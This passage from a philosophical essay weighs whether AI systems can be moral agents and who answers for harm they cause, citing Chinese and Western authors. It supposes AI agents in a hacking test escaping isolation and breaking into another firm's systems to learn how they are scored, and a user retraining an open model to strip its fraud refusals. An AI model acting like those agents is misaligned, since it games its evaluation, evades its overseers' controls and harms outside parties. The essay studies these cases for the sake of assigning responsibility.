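On agency, Yang stops short of claiming that machines are equal to humans. Yang thinks Moor's explicit agents meet the basic definition of a moral agent, but divides agents into "perfect" and "imperfect" ones. Normal, rational adults are perfect agents with full moral rights, while adolescents and social robots are imperfect agents with only some. In Yang's view, adults must supervise and educate both adolescents and robots, rather like the head of a family.

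The comparison with adolescents answers the possible objection that supervision alone rules out agency. A fifteen-year-old who hits her brother is partly responsible, even though her parents can take away her phone and make her apologise. But people hold her partly responsible because she partly understands what she did. Gan would want to know what a robot partly understands, and the comparison doesn't show this. Adolescents also normally grow out of supervision, while Yang says that humans will remain the guardians.

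Yang is writing mainly about future robots. In a footnote, Yang says the paper concerns social robots built on strong AI that closely resemble mature humans in how they look, behave, communicate, think and reason. Yang names Sophia, a robot to which Saudi Arabia gave citizenship, and Ava, from the film *Ex Machina*, as prototypes, and reserves full moral status for robots more advanced than Ava. Gan's point about prewritten software is much weaker against such robots. If Gan meant only the robots of 2017, he and Yang could both be right, though Gan's title suggests a broader claim.

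Ava is a strange model for Yang to choose. In the film, she wins a young man's trust, uses him to escape and leaves him locked in. Her behaviour does not support the idea that such robots follow human moral principles, though it does make it tempting to call her responsible.

### Adapting the rules

Wu Tongli, another Chinese author, reaches a similar conclusion by criticizing the philosopher JeeLoo Liu's proposed rules for robots, which are based on the Confucian virtues of loyalty, reciprocity and humanity. Under these rules, a robot's first duty is loyalty to its assigned role, so a self-driving car must protect its passengers. Hou reports Wu's objection that a car might sometimes have reason to put a child or a pregnant pedestrian first. Wu thinks Liu's approach treats people as responsible subjects and machines as things that merely obey.

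Wu proposes instead that an AI system is truly autonomous and should count as a 道德主体, or moral subject, if it can judge a situation independently, adjust its rules and decide accordingly. According to Hou, Wu doesn't mean that the system's autonomy is like a human's. Wu's standard resembles Floridi and Sanders's adaptability, but it is more demanding because the system must also judge what the situation calls for.

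Wu's account answers the complaint about prewritten rules quite well. It also puts agency much closer to current machines than Yang's does, since a language model can already read a situation and depart from a general instruction when following it would hurt someone. But a good delivery-routing program also judges situations and adjusts rules in heavy traffic. To exclude it, Wu would have to say that the adjustments must be made for moral reasons, which again raises Gan's question about understanding.

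Luo Ao and Li Tao (2026), of Beijing Normal University, give an account that is less bold than it sounds. Their paper, *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能* ("The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Based on Moral Regulation Mechanisms"), describes three stages of AI. Narrow AI is a tool that carries its designers' moral rules. Strong AI becomes a "collaborative moral subject" that works out moral decisions with people. Superintelligent AI becomes a "quasi-subject" that adjusts itself to its environment and is no longer fully controlled by its original program or by human will.

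Luo and Li's early example of a quasi-subject is a system in Hangzhou that analyses traffic flow and changes the timing of traffic lights. It is an odd choice for the superintelligent stage, because controlling traffic lights is a narrow task. They accept that existing systems still fall essentially short of real moral subjects. They base AI's place in ethics on its role as an intermediary, an idea they take from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek. A technology can make some things more noticeable and others less so, and encourage some actions and discourage others. For example, a chatbot that makes answers easy to get may also make its users less likely to check them, even if it is not any sort of subject.

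The term "quasi-subject" therefore doesn't reliably show which side someone is on. Duan used a similar term for a mere imitation of a subject, while Luo and Li use theirs for a machine that is becoming one.

### Why matching conduct may not be enough

Ho's paper gives Gan's side a good reply to Yang and Sullins. Ho concedes that a well-behaved robot can be called a moral agent if the question is whether it can work unsupervised, but argues against "moral anthropomorphism", the further view that whatever moral rules apply to humans apply equally to such robots.

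Ho starts with a boy who has bad tooth decay and refuses to sit in the dentist's chair. His father may hold him down for the treatment, but a classmate's mother may not without the father's consent. The treatment would do the boy just as much good either way, but the father's relationship with his son gives him an extra reason to act.

Ho thinks people have a weaker reason of this kind towards strangers. Suppose an old man is sobbing on a park bench and tells a passer-by to go away. She may stay a little longer and try to comfort him. A robot may call for help or contact his family, Ho says, but it should not keep trying to console him against his wishes. The woman and the man both take part in human relationships, where people expect some goodwill from each other and can resent its absence, but the robot doesn't, however kind its words are. Ho concludes that robots should leave the factory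 with the ability to overrule people for their own good switched off, and that owners should decide whether to switch it on.

If Ho is right, two beings can behave identically without having the same moral reasons. This is a serious problem for Yang's claim that we need to look only at outward conduct. It also helps Gan more than repeating that robots have no free will, because it shows how an inner life could affect what someone is morally permitted to do.

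The argument has a weakness. Ho says the woman's extra reason comes from her place in human relationships, but part of the explanation is that she really cares. She might, however, be comforting the man because her date is watching. If she still has the extra reason in that case, it doesn't come from real concern. Ho could answer that she is at least capable of concern, and the robot isn't.

That answer depends on Ho's assumption that the robot lacks personhood, which includes desires, emotions, self-awareness and plans for its own life. A machine with these traits could take part in relationships, and Ho says it should have human rights but thinks nobody should build one. So the argument supports Gan's view of machines without an inner life, but leaves open whether a future machine could have one.

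### Words and facts

If everyone stopped using the term "moral agent", Gan would have little left to dispute with Floridi and Sanders. They could agree that a machine adapts and causes good or harm, and that it is not to blame. Moor's explicit agents would still raise a real question about whether something without consciousness can act on moral principles, but Moor doesn't ask anyone to give them rights. Gan would still disagree with Sullins and Yang, because both would give some robots rights that Gan would refuse them.

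Other disagreements are about what machines are like or could become. According to Sullins, Dennett thought a culpable agent needs beliefs about its beliefs and desires about its desires. He thought no existing machine had these but saw no reason why a future one couldn't. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, also sets demanding conditions, such as being responsive to moral reasons, and argues that artificial moral agents are possible. Wang and Ma allow, on functionalist grounds, that AI could be conscious. They could all accept most of Gan's list and still think he is wrong about what machines can become.

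Both sides of the debate include Chinese and Western writers. Bringsjord and Brey are much closer to Gan's view than Yang is, and Yang relies heavily on Moor and Sullins. In China, Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("Ontology Analysis on the Subject Qualification of Generative Artificial Intelligence"), complain that the debate has stayed with functions and practical needs. They return to what "subject" and "person" mean and deny that generative AI can be either. The Marxist paper *Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* also warns that if people hand moral judgement over to machines, their own capacity for it will shrink. That would be a reason not to treat machines as moral subjects even if some of them met the conditions.

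Part of the disagreement is also moral, and neither definitions nor facts about machines would settle it. Two people might agree that a robot nurse feels nothing, that it looks after its patients better than most humans would, and that it is an agent in Sullins's sense, but still disagree about whether a patient owes it any thanks.

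## Whether responsibility can stay with designers and users

In describing Gan's 2017 article, Yang does not mention whom Gan would hold responsible when a robot harms someone, so any answer must be inferred from Gan's premises. Only moral agents can deserve blame, and robots are not moral agents. So if anyone deserves blame for what a robot does, it is a person, such as its designer or user.

Du Yanyong (2017) reached a firmer version of this conclusion the same year in *机器人伦理中的道德责任问题研究* ("On the Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics"). Du thinks that robots cannot bear moral responsibility on their own, no matter how autonomous they become or how well they learn, and that the people and organisations behind them should bear it, including designers, manufacturers, users and government bodies. According to Du, most legal scholars writing about driverless cars would likewise hold the manufacturer,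 the seller and the user liable, not the car.

The inference shows that the robot is not to blame, but it doesn't follow that somebody else is. When lightning kills a walker, for example, nobody is to blame. To conclude that some person must answer for every harm a robot does, Gan would need to add that some person always meets the conditions for blame. Du seems to see that responsibility doesn't automatically fall on someone, because Du wants specific mechanisms for assigning it, to prevent "organised irresponsibility", in which many people contribute to a harm and none of them answers for it.

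### The responsibility gap

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people were asking who is responsible for injuries and deaths caused by computer errors well before learning machines became common. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines make the problem worse. In his view, people are responsible for an outcome only if they know enough about what will happen and have enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, someone usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave and is responsible if it fails in normal use. An operator who ignores the instructions is responsible for the result.

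A machine that learns can upset this arrangement, because nobody wrote out its behaviour in advance. If it goes on learning by trial and error after its sale, it will make some errors as part of the method. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict exactly what it will do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody will be to blame under traditional ideas of responsibility.

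David Danks and Mike Kirby, quoted in the forum post *The AI responsibility dilemma*, give the example of an empty self-driving taxi that parks itself to reduce congestion. Someone hails it, and on the way it hits a pedestrian on a crossing. Danks and Kirby point out that the designers often couldn't have predicted the taxi's exact behaviour, and that people typically want AI to find new or unexpected plans. Customers are therefore paying partly for the unpredictability.

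The need for someone to blame does not make a machine a moral agent, so it does not justify filling the responsibility gap by holding the machine responsible. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths in it. He concluded that it would be wrong to use a fully autonomous weapon, because neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the weapon itself can fairly answer for the deaths it causes. Gan could likewise accept the gap and treat it as a reason to keep some machines out of use. Cheng and Zhang (2025), in *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, also take the gap seriously while rejecting functionalist models that equate an AI's agency with moral personhood.

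### Foreseeing a type of harm

Matthias's argument relies on a demanding idea of foresight. The taxi's makers could not have known that it would hit this pedestrian on this crossing, but they surely knew that a driverless car might hit somebody. Blame usually requires only knowledge of the general risk. A man who lets off fireworks in a crowded square can't predict whom he will burn, but people would still blame him for the injury.

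On this reply, the makers are at fault for releasing the taxi without enough testing or without a reliable way to stop it. That covers many, but not all, of the cases in which the machine's exact behaviour surprised everyone. Suppose the makers tested the taxi thoroughly and it is much safer than a human driver, but it still hits someone. Though they foresaw this type of harm, they may have done nothing wrong.

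A careful human driver can also hit someone without being at fault, so blameless accidents are not new. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter published by Cambridge, goes further and denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. This is plausible if a gap means more than an ordinary blameless accident, but it would still not give Gan a person to blame for every harm.

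Alvin Chen, of Academia Sinica in Taiwan, also thinks the gap is avoidable. In *Artificial Intelligence and Artificial Moral Agents*, Chen argues that the gap exists only because of the way machine ethics describes artificial agents. Legal and political theorists had ideas about artificial agents with moral capacities long before generative AI, and Chen uses these to reassess how AI can take responsibility. Gan, who wants responsibility to stay with people, could not easily accept this argument.

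### Dividing responsibility and spreading it

Several people may each have contributed to the taxi accident. Duan Weiwen, whose 2017 paper Hou summarises, proposes a model that relates control of the system, the AI and its designer, and ordinary users, instead of simply opposing humans to AI. Duan separates responsibility for designing an artificial agent from responsibility for controlling it, in order to work out who answers for trouble it causes. Duan also thinks that designers have responsibilities to society as a whole, not only to their users.

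If the taxi can't recognise pedestrians in dark coats, the people who designed and tested its vision system are the first people to ask. If the operator sent it out in fog against the designers' instructions, the operator has more to answer for. This division is harder to apply when a system keeps learning from the operator's passengers and streets, because the operator then changes the system's design by using it. If the designers and the operator both did their jobs well, dividing the duties between them won't identify anyone to blame.

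Another approach is to spread responsibility over a group. The Shanghai University paper *试论人工智能的伦理责任* ("On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence", 2020) proposes an "extended" agent that includes other people and non-human entities, so that all parties connected with a machine can share responsibility for what it does. The paper rejects both treating intelligent machines as slaves and making them moral agents in their own right. Gan would presumably refuse to count the machine as part of an agent, but he could accept sharing responsibility among the people involved.

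If a hundred people each have a small share of responsibility, they may all wait for someone else to act. Du wants to prevent this organised irresponsibility. Chinese measures on AI ethics, which *Xinmin Evening News* described in October 2025, address it by making universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies each responsible for managing the ethics of their own AI work. Reviewers must also check that responsibility is traceable, with logs covering data, algorithms, models and systems, so that investigators can find the stage at which something went wrong and identify the person responsible.

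If an organisation assigns a duty to a named person before releasing a system, neglect of that duty is easier to identify afterwards. This fits well with Gan's later view that decent conduct in a large society depends on institutions. But logs can only show who did what. Investigators still have to judge whether that person should have acted differently, and sometimes the person will not have been at fault.

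### Paying without being to blame

Some of the worry about responsibility gaps comes from treating moral blame and legal liability as the same thing. Gunkel (2017), in *Mind the gap*, follows the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur in contrasting them. Responsibility has a fairly settled meaning in law, where it is an obligation to compensate for harm or submit to punishment, but the philosophical concept is much vaguer.

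A law can require compensation without finding anyone at fault. Under strict product liability, a bakery may have to pay a customer who breaks a tooth on a stone in a loaf, even if it checked its flour carefully. Legislators could treat the maker or operator of a self-driving taxi the same way. They would have to decide who can best afford the cost or prevent the next accident.

The law could even make the AI itself liable. Shi Guanbin (2019), a law professor at Hainan University, argues in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil Subject Status of Artificial Intelligence") that legal theory doesn't rule out civil legal status for AI. A compulsory insurance fund, modelled on a company's registered capital, would give the AI assets to compensate victims with. Shi sees no urgent need to grant AI this status, because existing law can still handle the problems, and thinks the decision should depend on whether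 it serves human interests. Gan could accept such a scheme and still hold that the AI has done nothing wrong.

Punishment is different because it normally expresses blame. Ye argues that AI is not a fit subject for criminal punishment, partly because it can't feel the pleasure of crime or the pain of a penalty. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher described a resulting "retribution gap": people who suffer harm look for a wrongdoer to punish, but a robot is unsuitable and the humans behind it may not deserve punishment. Insurance doesn't close this gap, because the pedestrian's family might be fully compensated and still want someone to admit wrongdoing.

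### A break-in during a test

Suppose a developer is testing how well several hundred AI agents can hack, on computers it believes are cut off from the internet. The agents set up a message board, and most of them use it to plan and carry out an attack that breaks into another company's systems, apparently to find out how the test is scored. That company sues the developer, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of weak safeguards.

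On Gan's view, the agents are not to blame, so any blame would fall on the people who trained them, set up the test and decided that the isolation was good enough. Those people could use Matthias's argument in their defence, because it would have been hard to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate through a message board to find out how they were being scored.

But the type of harm was easier to foresee. The developer was testing how well the agents could hack, and one obvious reason to isolate such agents is that they could damage other people's systems. This doesn't prove the developer was at fault, since isolating the agents is also evidence of care, and reasonable precautions sometimes fail. Much depends on how good the isolation was and what the staff knew about its weaknesses. After one such break-in, anyone who ran a similar test would find it much harder to claim they were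 surprised.

The developer designed the agents and controlled the test, so Duan's distinction doesn't move any responsibility to another company. It could still matter inside the firm, where the people who trained the agents may not be the people who isolated them. But the lawsuit is against the firm itself. Courtenage (2023) notes in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility* that people generally think of companies as moral agents that can be responsible for what they do. Gan would probably have to assign moral blame to the firm's managers and staff, while accepting that a court could hold the firm liable.

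Calling the agents responsible as well would add little in practice. Whether or not the developer blames them, it can study why they did it and design better tests, and it would have the same reasons to retrain them or shut them down. The agents also have no money to compensate the other company. If blame were appropriate, it ought to distinguish the agents that joined the attack from those that didn't, but it is unclear how anyone could act on that distinction if the agents were temporary copies of the same model.

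Someone who accepts Yang's idea of supervised, "imperfect" agents could reply that blaming the agents need not excuse anyone else. Parents who ignore a teenager's repeated thefts are at fault even though the teenager is too. This is right, so Gan's opponents can also hold the developer responsible. Even Luo and Li, who describe advanced AI as a quasi-subject, propose remedies for people to carry out, such as designing systems with values in mind and sharing governance among many parties.

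*Can an AI Agent be a Moral Subject* warns that assigning responsibility to machines would hide the real structures of power in society. A company facing a lawsuit has a motive to talk more about its AI agents' decisions than its managers' decisions.

### When a user alters the model

The roles separate more clearly when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Suppose the developer trained it to refuse to help with fraud. A man downloads it, retrains it until it stops refusing, and uses it to trick pensioners out of their savings. He knew what he was doing and intended the result, so there is no gap in responsibility. In Duan's terms, he is responsible for controlling the model and for part of its design.

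The developer may share the blame, because it could have foreseen that somebody would remove the refusals, and it can't recall a model once other people have copies. Its fair share of the blame depends on what the model makes possible. The man could have written a fraudulent email himself, so the developer's contribution to this crime seems small. It would be much larger if the model had enabled him to make a weapon he could never have made alone, and the developer had released the model without checking how easily users could remove its safeguards.

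An innocent alteration is harder to judge. Suppose a clinic retrains the same model to sort requests for appointments, and the retraining accidentally makes its answers about drug doses less reliable. A patient asks it about her tablets, follows its answer and takes too many. The developer didn't make the change, and the clinic didn't know that retraining had affected those answers. If neither had any reason to test for this, Matthias's responsibility gap is real, and Gan's denial that the model is an agent doesn't close it. Once such side effects of retraining are widely known, the clinic has a duty to test for them before letting patients use the model, and the developer has a duty to warn the clinic.
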